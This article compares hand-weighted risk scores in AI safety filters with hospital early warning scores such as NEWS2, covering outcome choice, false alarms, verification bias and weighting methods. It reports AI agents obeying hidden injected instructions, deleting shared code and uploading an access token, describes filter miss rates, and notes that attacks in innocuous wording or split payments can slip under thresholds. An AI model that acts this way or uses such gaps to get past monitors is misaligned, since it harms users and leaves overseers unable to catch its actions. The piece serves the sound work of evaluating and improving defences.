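# Hand-weighted risk scores in AI safety filters and the lessons of medical early warning scores

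## What a point score is and how hospitals and AI filters use one

A point score is a way of judging risk by addition. Its designer lists warning signs and gives each a fixed number of points. The user adds up the points for the signs that are present and acts when the total reaches a set level. Medicine has relied on such scores for decades. Early warning scores are among the most familiar. Hospital staff calculate them from pulse, breathing and other vital signs to identify patients on the ward who are getting worse.

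In 2026 several developers described AI safety filters that work in much the same way. A safety filter is software that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, and can let a case through, warn, block or call in a person. These filters add points for suspicious signals, such as a phrase that often appears in attempts to get around a model's rules, or an attempt to read a file of passwords. They are new, and most of the evidence on them so far comes from the people who built them. The comparison with early warning scores is useful because those scores have been in use for about three decades and have a large literature on their construction, accuracy and failures.

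### The formula

Suppose a score has *k* signals. Let $x_i$ equal 1 if signal *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $w_i$ be the points for that signal. The total is

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k,$$

and the score triggers a response when $S \ge t$, where *t* is the threshold. A point score, in other words, is a weighted sum compared with a threshold. Technical papers often call it an additive score.

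Most real scores are a little more complicated. Heart rate is a number rather than a yes-or-no finding, so the designer divides its range into bands and gives each band its own points. A score may also have several thresholds, each with a stronger response than the one below it.

A statistician can estimate the points in the formula from records of past cases, or a group of experts can choose them by judgment. A score is hand-weighted when people choose the points, as in the main hospital example here and most of the AI filters.

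### One patient, scored with NEWS2

The hospital example is the UK's National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which dates from 2012. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, describes the current version, NEWS2, in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). NEWS2 scores six measurements that ward staff already take and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Each measurement scores 0 if it is in its normal range and 1, 2 or 3 if it is not, depending on how far outside the range it is. The clinicians who designed NEWS set these points by adjusting the ones in earlier scores.

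The patient in this example is awake and alert, has a mild fever, and is breathing ordinary air a little fast. In the table, oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, and systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood pressure readings.

| Measurement | This patient | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
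| Oxygen saturation (%) | 94 | 94–95 | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 105 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 105 | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.4 | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

With a total of 1 to 4, a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more. A total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent review. The Royal College of Physicians expects a ward doctor or an acute team nurse to carry out this review and decide quickly whether the patient needs a team with critical care skills. Staff should repeat the measurements at least once an hour until the review has produced a plan. At 7 or above, a critical care team should come as an emergency, and staff should monitor the patient continuously.

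Any single measurement that scores 3 also triggers an urgent review, whatever the total, but this patient has none. A busy nurse might reasonably let any one of the readings in the table pass, so the case for a doctor's visit rests entirely on the total. If the patient had needed extra oxygen to hold the same saturation of 94%, the total would have been 8, which triggers an emergency response.

### Why hospitals adopted point scores

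Hospital staff were missing patients in decline. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) traces the scores back to late twentieth-century research that documented adverse events and unnecessary deaths on hospital wards. The Royal College of Physicians cites surveys that link about a third of potentially preventable deaths in the UK to poor clinical monitoring. In many of the others, someone had noticed the deterioration, but the response was too slow or came from people with too little experience. A score with thresholds addresses both problems by turning a set of readings into an instruction about who should come and how fast.

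Point scores suited paper charts because a nurse with a pen can add seven small whole numbers at the bedside but cannot run a statistical model. According to NIHR Evidence, the plain-language research service of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, paper charts also limited how much data a score could use and left no room for finer calculation about the individual patient. The designers of NEWS knowingly accepted these limits. They worried that staff would never use a complicated score, that an oversensitive one would swamp response teams with alerts, and that an insensitive one would never alert them.

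They also wanted one score for the whole country. Before 2012, British hospitals used many scores, sometimes several within one building. These used different measurements and points, so the same patient could look sicker in one ward than in the next, and a nurse who changed jobs had to learn a new scoring system.

Hospitals in the Netherlands, the United States, Australia and Ireland routinely use early warning scores. Gerry and colleagues estimate that the scores are used hundreds of millions of times a year, probably more than any other type of clinical prediction model. England's health service now requires NEWS2 in acute hospitals and ambulances (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026, *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*). Many hospitals have moved the chart onto a computer, so staff mostly no longer need to add up the points at the bedside. A computer could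 handle a far more elaborate calculation, but the Royal College of Physicians asks that software keep the points and thresholds exactly as they are, so that a 6 means the same thing everywhere.

### The same form in AI filters

Many applications connect to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) through a proxy, a program that inspects each request on its way to the model. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a point score for such a proxy. The filter compares each message with lists of suspicious phrases. An order to switch into "developer mode" adds 0.5, a phrase that plants an instruction for later adds 0.4, and a claim that an administrator has approved the request adds 0.3. The filter blocks at 0.7, so it would block a message that contains both the order and the claim, which scores 0.8. The score also rises when suspicious messages recur over a conversation.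 Multiplying everything by ten would give points of 5, 4 and 3 and a threshold of 7 without changing how the score works.

Other filters score AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, open files or make payments. *FinHarness* (2026) covers agents in finance. Just before an agent uses a tool, one part of the filter adds 0.40 for an unusually large amount, 0.35 for text that looks like an injected instruction and 0.25 for a high-risk product code, and caps the sum at 0.70. The security company Palo Alto Networks sells a product that scores whole agents rather than single actions. According to the company's *Risk Severity Calculations*, each risk found in an agent adds 100, 50, 25 or 10 points, depending on its severity. The agent's label rises from low to medium at 25 points, to high at 75 and to critical at 150, so an agent with three medium risks gets the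 same "high" label as an agent with one critical risk.

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) applies a point score to skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Each package is rated from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, including how far damage could spread and how hard an action is to undo. The formula multiplies three of the ratings by 2 and the other two by 1.5, then divides the sum by 2.7 to give a score from 0 to 10. A package counts as suspicious if it scores at least 4.0 and as malicious if it scores at least 7.0.

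The system in *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026), built for agents on the OpenClaw platform, has the graded responses most like those of NEWS. Weighted rules pick out suspicious text, and the resulting risk builds up over a session and expires after a time. As the risk rises, the system first adds a warning to the agent's prompt, then blocks the riskier tools, and then stops the agent from starting sub-agents. Li's reasoning, which would be familiar to hospital staff, is that one weak signal seldom justifies a flat refusal, but repeated signals should eventually have consequences. Unlike a rising NEWS2 total, which brings more skilled people to the bedside, a rising total in Li's system takes abilities away from the agent.

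*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum to sort an agent's shell commands into allow, warn and deny. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a partly additive score to help decide which actions need closer review.

Builders use point scores mostly for practical reasons. A proxy has to decide on every request before it reaches the model. Checking each request with a second language model would add 100 to 500 milliseconds, by Corll's estimate. It would also cost money, and the second model could itself follow the instructions it was supposed to catch. Adding up points takes microseconds and needs no training data.

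The other attraction is that a person can check the result. The same input always gives the same total, and an operator can see which signals contributed to a block. Liu and colleagues store a trace of these signals with every decision and describe their total as "an auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability."

Using a formula does not guarantee these advantages. In the score for skills, a language model assigns the five ratings, so adding them up saves no model call, and the only advantage left is a single number that people can interpret. A trace can show that a request reached 0.8 because it contained two phrases worth 0.5 and 0.3, but not why the phrases should be worth that much. The points can be wrong even when the score is fast and transparent.

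### Misuse and misbehavior

AI filters flag both misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, and misbehavior, in which the AI system itself takes a harmful or unauthorized action. The two are easy to confuse. An agent may misbehave on its own or because someone has hidden instructions in a web page or document that it reads. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

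Misuse by a user and misbehavior by an AI can occur separately. A user may repeatedly ask a chatbot for help with a crime and be refused every time, which is misuse without misbehavior. Another user may ask an agent to summarize a web page on which a stranger has hidden an instruction to send out the user's files. If the agent obeys, it has misbehaved, though the user did nothing wrong. Suspending the account might make sense in the first case, but in the second it would punish the victim, and the useful response is to stop the agent.

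The signals also differ, since a misuse score mostly uses what people write, as Corll's does, while a misbehavior score mostly uses what the agent does. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) starts with conversations and then adapts its method to agents. In a conversation, one of its detectors tracks the language of the model's refusals. For an agent, the same detector would track how powerful the tools in use are, how many data sources the agent accesses and how often it reads sensitive records. Each of those actions might be permitted on its own, but an agent that makes many small, permitted database queries can end up copying the whole customer list.

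Some filters score both the user's requests and the agent's next action. *FinHarness* keeps a separate risk score for each and uses the higher one. This makes it hard for a low score on one to hide danger in the other, but the combined score doesn't show which of the two triggered the alarm.

### An invented score for an agent's session

The score below is invented, because real filters include a lot of product detail that makes the mechanics harder to see. Its points are not based on data. It flags misbehavior by an AI agent during one working session, and each signal counts once, however often it occurs.

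| Signal during the session (invented example) | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to read a credential file, which holds passwords or access keys | 3 |
| The agent sends data to an address outside an approved list | 2 |
| The agent deletes or overwrites files outside its working folder | 2 |
| The agent reads outside text that contains instructions addressed to an AI | 1 |
| The agent retries an action after a refusal | 1 |

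The total can range from 0 to 9. When it reaches the threshold of 4, the filter pauses the session and calls a human reviewer. No single signal is enough to reach the threshold, but a credential file plus any other signal is, and so are the two 2-point signals together. Of the 32 possible combinations of signals, 21 raise an alert.

In one session, an engineer asks the agent to repair a program that publishes a website. The agent opens the credential file (3 points) because the program needs the access key inside it, and retries a refused command (1 point). The total is 4, so the filter pauses the session, although nothing is wrong. In another session, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions (1 point) and obeys them by sending a customer file to an address not on the list (2 points). The total is 3, which is too low for anyone to get a call.

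### Counting hits and false alarms

Those sessions are a false alarm and a miss, the two errors any score with a threshold can make. To measure how often they happen, researchers sort cases with known outcomes into a two-by-two table. For NEWS2, the columns would hold patients who did and did not deteriorate. The counts below come from Corll's test of the proxy filter on 10,654 conversations.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
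|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 534 | 121 | 655 |
| **Not flagged** | 54 | 9,945 | 9,999 |
| **Total** | 588 | 10,066 | 10,654 |

The table gives four measures. Sensitivity, or recall in machine learning, is the share of true events that the score flags, here 534 of 588 attacks, or 90.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the score flags, here 121 of 10,066, or 1.2%. Positive predictive value, or precision in machine learning, is the share of flagged cases that are true events, here 534 of 655, or 81.5%. The base rate is the share of all scored cases that are true events, here 588 of 10,654, or 5.5%.

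People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. Both use the same 121 wrongly flagged conversations, which make up little more than 1% of the harmless conversations but 18.5% of the flagged ones. A reviewer working through the alerts would notice the second figure. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the score gets right, is less informative than any of the other four measures. Corll's filter reaches 98.4%, but a filter that never flagged anything would reach 94.5% on the same conversations, because most of them are harmless.

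The figures also depend on which conversations went into the table. The harmless ones are nearly all real exchanges with ChatGPT. Corll constructed the attacks, mostly from phrases in a published collection of adversarial prompts, because no public set of real multi-turn injection attacks existed. The sensitivity of 90.8% therefore applies to attacks that use recognizable wording. The filter caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attackers kept their language innocuous, and Corll left those out of the count as a different problem. The base rate of 5.5% reflects how many conversations of each sort Corll gathered. If attacks were rarer in real traffic, the filter would have a lower positive predictive value, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

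## Defining the event the score should predict

Corll had to decide which conversations counted as attacks. Anyone who builds or tests a score must similarly decide what event it should predict (the outcome), how soon the event should follow, and who judges whether it happened. Experts can set the points of a hand-weighted score without outcome data, but they need an outcome to test the score and choose a sensible threshold. If the outcome is a poor stand-in for what people care about, a score can pass its tests and still be of little use.

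### Death, cardiac arrest or intensive care

Hospital staff want to know whether a patient is getting worse in a way that treatment could stop. Hospital databases have no field for that, so researchers use recorded events instead. Of the 84 studies in Gerry and colleagues' review that tested a score on new data, 66 used death, 22 used unplanned admission to intensive care, and 17 used a combination of the two.

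Death and cardiac arrest are easy to record and hard to dispute. But both often come very late in a patient's decline, according to *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*, a plan for agreeing on a definition of the deteriorating patient. Cardiac arrests are also rare, even in large datasets. Transfer to intensive care is more common, but it is a decision that depends on the clinician's opinion, the patient's wishes about treatment, whether a bed is free, and the hospital's rules for responding to early warning scores. Those rules make it partly circular to test a score against transfers, because a score that prompts transfers will seem to predict them.

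The choice of outcome also changes how good a score looks. Churpek, Yuen and Edelson (2013), in *Predicting clinical deterioration in the hospital*, used the records of 59,643 ward patients to build models that predicted death, cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care, each within 24 hours of a set of vital signs. The models ranked patients best when the outcome was death (AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82) and worst when it was transfer to intensive care (0.68 to 0.71). A developer could therefore report a better figure by changing only the outcome. Combining the events wouldn't remove the problem, because the 2,638 transfers far outnumbered the 291 deaths and 109 cardiac arrests, so a combined outcome would mostly measure who went to intensive care.

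Researchers must also choose a time horizon. Gerry and colleagues examined 23 development studies, of which eight used 24 hours and nine used 30 days or the whole hospital stay. A long horizon favors signs of general ill health, such as frailty, over signs that a patient needs urgent care. Gerry and colleagues recommend a horizon of a few days at most and an outcome that appropriate treatment can prevent.

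Most hospital deaths don't meet that second condition. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, had experienced doctors review 3,400 deaths in England. The doctors judged that 123 of them, or 3.6%, were probably avoidable. Avoidable death might seem the better outcome, but it is hard to label. When two doctors reviewed the same case, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

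Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, tried a more useful outcome. They randomly sampled adults who had a NEWS2 score at a Sheffield emergency department, leaving 3,990 after exclusions. Experts used an agreed list of 34 treatments to decide whether each patient had received, or should have received, a treatment that could not wait. The kappa for agreement between the experts was 0.89.

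In that sample, 164 patients needed urgent treatment and 71 died within a week, but only 40 were in both groups. Counting only deaths would have missed three-quarters of the patients who needed urgent treatment. NEWS2 reached its urgent threshold of 5 in 85 of the 164, a sensitivity of 51.8%. It did especially badly with emergency surgery, open fractures, insulin infusions and limb-threatening injuries, where 37 of 45 patients scored 4 or less. Its AUROC was 0.807 for urgent treatment and 0.865 for death, but the difference could be due to chance.

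People can disagree about how to define even a narrower outcome. Much of the argument about the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used in American hospitals, is about how to define sepsis.

### When treatment works

Suppose a doctor answers an alert, finds an infection and gives antibiotics, and the patient goes home well. If the score is meant to predict death or intensive care, the alert counts as a false alarm and lowers the score's measured accuracy, even though the alert led to the result the hospital wanted.

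In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) point out that a statistical model trained on such data will treat these patients as never having been in danger. It may then learn to find the patients who deteriorate regardless of treatment. To illustrate this, they compared two single measurements as predictors of death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Low hemoglobin, which can be a sign of treatable bleeding, predicted death no better than chance, while age, which nobody can treat, did far better. That doesn't mean a doctor called to an anemic patient should visit the oldest person on the ward instead. One hemoglobin reading might be a weak predictor anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that treatment erased the link, but it shows that ranking measurements by predictive accuracy can be very misleading.

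Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models linked to the most effective treatments may look the least accurate once hospitals start using them. They also describe the opposite error. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, and the data will seem to confirm the prediction.

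The first problem is worse for AI filters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check on the actions of an AI agent that mainly writes software. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another route. It uses AI models rather than points, but a point score that blocked actions would face the same difficulty. Suppose the filter stops an agent from uploading a file to an unknown address. No data leaves and nobody complains. If the score is supposed to predict actual harm, the block counts as a false alarm, whether the upload was a theft or a routine backup.

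Some flagged patients die despite hospital treatment, and those deaths count as correct predictions for the score. If a filter's block always works, no flagged case leads to harm, so even a perfect filter would have a positive predictive value of zero when measured against realized harm.

Blocking an action prevents its outcome, so a reviewer can judge the attempt instead. In Goodacre and colleagues' study, experts judged what treatment each patient needed, whether or not the patient survived. A reviewer of blocked actions can likewise judge what the action would have done, or run it in an isolated copy of the system to find out, and ask whether the user had authorized it.

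### The cases nobody reviews

Judging attempts takes time, so a team with few reviewers will naturally start with the cases that the score flagged. The team can then calculate the score's positive predictive value but learns nothing about the cases the score missed. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check.

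Suppose a filter scores 10,000 agent sessions and flags 200. Reviewers read only those 200 and find misbehavior in 90, so the positive predictive value is 45%. The filter's sensitivity would appear to be 100% however many cases it missed, because the reviewers know only about cases it flagged.

To find out, the team randomly samples 980 of the 9,800 unflagged sessions and finds misbehavior in 6. The sample is a tenth of the unflagged sessions, so each case in it represents about ten.

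| Invented example | Misbehavior | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, all reviewed** | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| **Not flagged, random sample** | 6 | 974 | 980 |
| **Not flagged, estimate for all** | 60 | 9,740 | 9,800 |

In general, if reviewers find *F* true events among the flagged cases, and *m* more in a random sample of *n* from the *N* unflagged cases, then

$$\text{estimated sensitivity} = \frac{F}{F + N \times m/n} = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}800 \times 6/980} = 60\%.$$

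The sample also gives the false-positive rate: 110 out of an estimated 9,850 harmless sessions, or 1.1%. A team that pooled the sessions it had read, without scaling up the misses found in the sample, would count 90 hits and 6 misses and wrongly report a sensitivity of 94%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example from cancer screening, where the correction lowers sensitivity from 91% to 57%. They mainly warn that the corrected estimate depends on a handful of missed cases, so one case more or less can change it a great deal. They cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

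The agent example has the same weakness. With only 6 misses in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 41% to 80%. A larger sample would narrow it. Reviewing a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold might also help, because misses are likely to be more common there. The team would then need to scale each group by its own sampling rate.

Random sampling is less likely to find a monitor's misses when misbehavior is very rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to human reviewers, and many of those conversations came from deliberate tests. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is a real check on misses because the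 reports did not depend on the monitor, but subtle misbehavior could escape both the employees and the monitor. A random sample of a thousand unflagged sessions would probably contain no serious case, so it could not show whether the monitor misses them either.

### What counts as one case

The agent example counted sessions, and counting single actions would have given different figures for the same filter. Hospital studies also differ in what they count as a case. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) reviewed 48 studies. In 34 of them a case was a whole hospital stay, in 12 it was one set of readings, and 2 studies did the analysis both ways. Among the studies of whole stays, some used only the first score and others used the highest.

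A patient might have readings taken every four hours and reach the threshold only on the last two of the six readings before death. The score caught two cases out of six if each reading is a case, but one out of one if the whole stay is, even though the warning came only hours before death. Counting stays also gives a score more chances to raise a false alarm on a patient who stays for weeks. Counting readings lets patients with many readings dominate the result. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* deals with this by picking one reading at random from each stay and repeating the draw 100 times.

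For an AI filter, the case could be one message or action, one session, or one account. A test that labels single actions would record no event when an agent copies a customer list through many small, permitted queries. A user who spreads a harmful request over five sessions will show up only at the account level. But several people may share an account, or a thief may take it over.

It makes sense to test a filter on the unit it acts on, such as single actions if it blocks actions or whole accounts if it suspends accounts. The choice of unit also affects how many alerts reviewers get. The time horizon matters too, since an agent may copy a password in one session and misuse it in another.

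### Four possible outcomes for an AI filter

A designer could define the outcome as a violation of the provider's policy, the presence of an attack phrase, an attempted harmful action, or realized harm. These four definitions often classify the same case differently, as these invented cases show. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's rules.

| Case | Policy violation | Attack phrase | Attempted harmful action | Realized harm |
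|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security researcher pastes in a known jailbreak and asks why it works | Depends on the policy | Yes | No | No |
| An agent obeys a hidden instruction to send out a customer file, and a filter blocks it | Not by the user | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fraudster politely asks for a letter that appears to come from a bank, and a victim pays | Yes | No | Yes, by the user | Yes, but the filter can't observe it |
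| An agent misreads an instruction and deletes shared code | Not by the user | No | Yes | Yes |

Attack phrases are the easiest outcome to label but the worst one to predict. They are signals rather than events, so a score that adds points for certain phrases will do well on cases chosen because they contain such phrases, as Corll's filter did. Realized harm is what people ultimately care about, but like death in medical scores, it is rare and comes late. A successful block also prevents the harm, so the data don't record it.

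Policy violations suit misuse better, provided that the reviewers have enough context. Suppose a security researcher asks for working attack code to test a client's network, and a criminal sends the same words. Only the researcher has the client's permission, and the conversation may not show it. If reviewers label both requests as violations, the score will get credit for stopping legitimate work, and if they label both as harmless, it will lose credit for stopping the criminal. More careful reading can't fix this, so the reviewers need a way to check the permission or a third label for cases they can't decide.

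For misbehavior, the best of the four events to predict is an attempted harmful or unauthorized action. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Neither incident involved an attacker, so a list of attack phrases would not have caught them.

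This outcome still leaves open what the user had authorized, and the answer can greatly affect the results. In Anthropic's own test, its filter for coding agents missed 17% of 52 real incidents in which an agent had gone too far, according to gu-log (2026). besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test, run with the older model Claude Sonnet 4.6, that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In that test, the filter missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81%. Both figures can be right, because the outside test used the cases where permission is hardest to judge.

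### A misuse cut-off for medical chatbots

*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) used policy violation as the outcome. The study sampled 1,500 medical chatbots that outside developers had built on ChatGPT and published in OpenAI's store. These were the 1,000 most used, plus 250 each from the middle and the bottom of the ranking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions, then gave it a misuse score based on OpenAI's rules about health consultations, scams, privacy and illegal activity.

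The researchers turned the scores into a yes-or-no label using K-means clustering, which split them into two groups so that each score was as close as possible to its group's average. The boundary fell at 0.45. With that cutoff, 49.8% of the chatbots counted as misuse, including 54.3% of the most used and 33.6% of the least used.

The researchers checked the cut-off in two ways. Experts reviewed the chatbots that scored between 0.35 and 0.55, where mistakes are most likely, and their agreement with the labels had a kappa of 0.82. People also reviewed a random fifth of the chatbots, which was a sound design because a random sample includes unflagged cases and so can reveal misses. But the reported results of this second check are inconsistent. Agreement was 89.5% to 92.0% and kappa was 0.95, yet kappa can never be higher than the share of agreement. With about half the chatbots flagged, 92%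 agreement would give a kappa of about 0.84, which is still high.

The agreement figures make the cut-off look better founded than it is. K-means will divide any set of varied scores into two groups. The groups were well separated here, but a different mix of chatbots could move the boundary. The cut-off also doesn't reflect whether it is worse to remove a useful chatbot or to leave a dangerous one in the store.

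The outcome is also broad. The researchers count suggesting possible diagnoses and interpreting lab results as forbidden health consultations, so a chatbot could count as misuse for advertising what many people would expect a medical chatbot to do. The human reviewers applied the same definitions to the same store listings, and their agreement with Gemini is good evidence that it applied the rules much as a person would. But the misuse score used no conversations with patients, so it can't be used to work out how many of the flagged chatbots harmed anyone.

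## Choosing the signals and their weights

Once the designer has an outcome to predict, they have to choose the signals and decide how many points each gets. People usually draw up the list of candidate signals, whatever method is used to set the points. In the hospital studies that Gerry and colleagues reviewed, developers considered a median of 12 candidates, and the finished scores used a median of seven.

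There are four common ways to set the points. A group of experts can agree on them, or the designer can weight every signal equally. A statistician can fit a regression to past cases and round the results to whole numbers, or have a computer search for the whole numbers that fit best. Unlike the regression and the computer search, expert agreement and equal weights don't need cases with known outcomes, which is a large part of their appeal in a field as new as AI safety filters.

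### How NEWS got its points

NEWS developed from several earlier scores. An early warning score appeared in 1997, and researchers tested a modified version, MEWS, in 2001. In 2010 a group in Portsmouth published ViEWS, built from vital signs that nurses had recorded in an electronic system called VitalPAC. ViEWS was better than 33 other published scores at separating patients who survived from those who died.

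By then the Royal College of Physicians had set up a working party to agree on one score for the whole country. Its members included doctors, nurses, an ambulance representative and a safety engineer from the College's patient network. In the preface to the College's report, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012), the group's chairman, Bryan Williams, writes that the weights and thresholds rested on a "performance analysis" of a large Portsmouth dataset. Yet Gerry and colleagues classify NEWS as based on expert consensus and ViEWS as statistical.

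Both descriptions of NEWS are probably right. A performance analysis measures how well a set of points ranks patients. It doesn't produce the points, as a regression would, so people still have to propose them and decide when they are good enough. The working party also made choices that couldn't be settled by data. It excluded children and pregnant women because their bodies respond differently to acute illness, and it valued having one system everywhere as well as finding the best one. It made the fairly modest claim that NEWS ranked patients by their risk of death as well as the best existing scores did.

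The working party drew on the database that the Portsmouth group had used to develop and validate ViEWS, so good results on it are weaker evidence than good results from another hospital would be. The wife of one member, Gary Smith, owned shares in the company that had developed VitalPAC with the Portsmouth hospitals. The Royal College of Physicians disclosed this, and the working party decided that Smith could stay. Still, its members could check their proposed points against data from many real patients. A developer who picks points for an AI filter without such data copies the form of NEWS without that check.

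### From regression coefficients to whole points

A statistician with enough past cases would usually start with logistic regression, which estimates how much each signal changes the odds of the outcome. (The odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The model is

$$\log(\text{odds}) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where each $x$ is 1 or 0, as in a point score. A signal with coefficient $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^b$.

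Coefficients are awkward to add up by hand, so the statistician turns them into points by dividing them all by the same number and rounding. Suppose three signals have coefficients of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, and the divisor is 0.45. Each point then adds 0.45 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.45}$, or about 1.57.

| Signals present (invented example) | Coefficient | Divided by 0.45 | Points | Odds multiplied by (fitted) | Odds multiplied by (from points) |
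|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.9 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| C | 1.3 | 2.89 | 3 | 3.67 | 3.86 |
| All three | 2.6 | 5.78 | 6 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

The rounding does little harm here. It overstates the odds for signals A and C by about 5% each, and for all three signals together by about 10%. If 1% of cases with no signals are true events, the risk with all three signals is 12.0% under the fitted model and 13.1% under the points. The eight possible combinations of signals stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

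A coarser scale would cause larger rounding errors. With a divisor of 0.9, the points become 0, 1 and 1. Signal A then adds nothing to the score, and B and C count the same even though C multiplies the odds by a factor 1.5 times as large as B's. Rounding errors can also add up when they all go in the same direction. Five signals with coefficients of 0.65 would each get 1 point on the original scale, and the score would understate the odds for a case with all five by a factor of 2.7.

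The same points can also imply different risks. Dividing by 0.4, the smallest coefficient, again gives 1, 2 and 3 points, but if each point stands for 0.4, all three signals together multiply the odds by only 11.0. Anyone who wants to read a risk off the total should therefore round the weights first, then use the data to estimate how much each point changes the odds.

### What bands leave out

A regression can use the exact breathing rate, but a paper chart has to group rates into bands. On the NEWS2 chart, 20 breaths a minute scores 0, while 21 and 24 both score 2. One extra breath, which a nurse could easily miscount, can therefore add two points, and the next three add none. If each breath really added 0.15 to the log odds, the patients at 21 and 24 would differ by 0.45, or a full point in the example above, yet they get the same score.

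Wide bands hide larger differences. Any systolic pressure from 111 to 219 scores 0 on the same chart, and the score uses only the current reading, so a patient whose pressure falls from 180 to 115 in an afternoon gets no points for the drop.

Bands have one advantage over a single coefficient. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, and bands can assign points to both, which a straight line can't do. A statistician could fit a curve instead, but a nurse couldn't easily work out the score by hand.

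AI filters run on computers, so they have less need for bands, but many of their signals still depend on a single threshold. The finance filter *FinHarness*, for example, adds points for an unusually large amount. A thief who learned the threshold could split one payment into several smaller ones, whereas patients don't adjust their blood pressure to lower their scores.

### Searching for whole numbers directly

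Rounding is a second step that the regression didn't plan for. When it removes a weak signal, the other weights stay where they were, even if they should now change to make up for the loss. RiskSLIM, a method developed by Ustun and Rudin, avoids this by looking only at whole-number weights from the start. As *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) sets out, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

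$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda \times (\text{number of signals used}).$$

Here $s_i$ is the total for case $i$, including a constant, and $y_i$ is 1 for a true event and −1 for a harmless case. The first part is the loss that logistic regression minimizes, which is small when true events have high totals and harmless cases have low ones. The second part limits the number of signals, because a signal is included only if leaving it out would raise the average loss by more than λ.

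The difficulty is the number of possibilities. With ten signals and weights from −5 to 5, there are about 26 billion combinations, and each extra signal multiplies that by 11. *FasterRisk* (2022) offers a shortcut that takes minutes on a small personal computer. It first finds many sets of ordinary, unrounded weights that are all nearly as good as the best. It then tries a wide range of multipliers on each set before rounding and keeps the multiplier that works best. (Multiplying by 2.22 is the same as dividing by 0.45, so this automates the choice of scale in the example above.)

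Minimizing this loss improves the ranking of cases only indirectly. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) therefore searches for whole-number weights that maximize a form of the AUROC. This method suits a team that only needs to decide which cases to review first.

These methods avoid most of the loss of accuracy that comes from using small whole numbers as weights. With good data, a designer can build a score that fits on a card and is nearly as accurate as the best weighted sum available. But the methods learn from labeled cases, just as regression does, so they can't make up for true events that nobody has recorded.

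### Why crude weights often work

Fitting weights to data often improves predictions less than people expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared experts' predictions with weighted sums of the same information. The table gives three of the comparisons. Its last three columns are correlations with the actual outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

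| What people tried to predict | Cases | Signals | Experts | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients had psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

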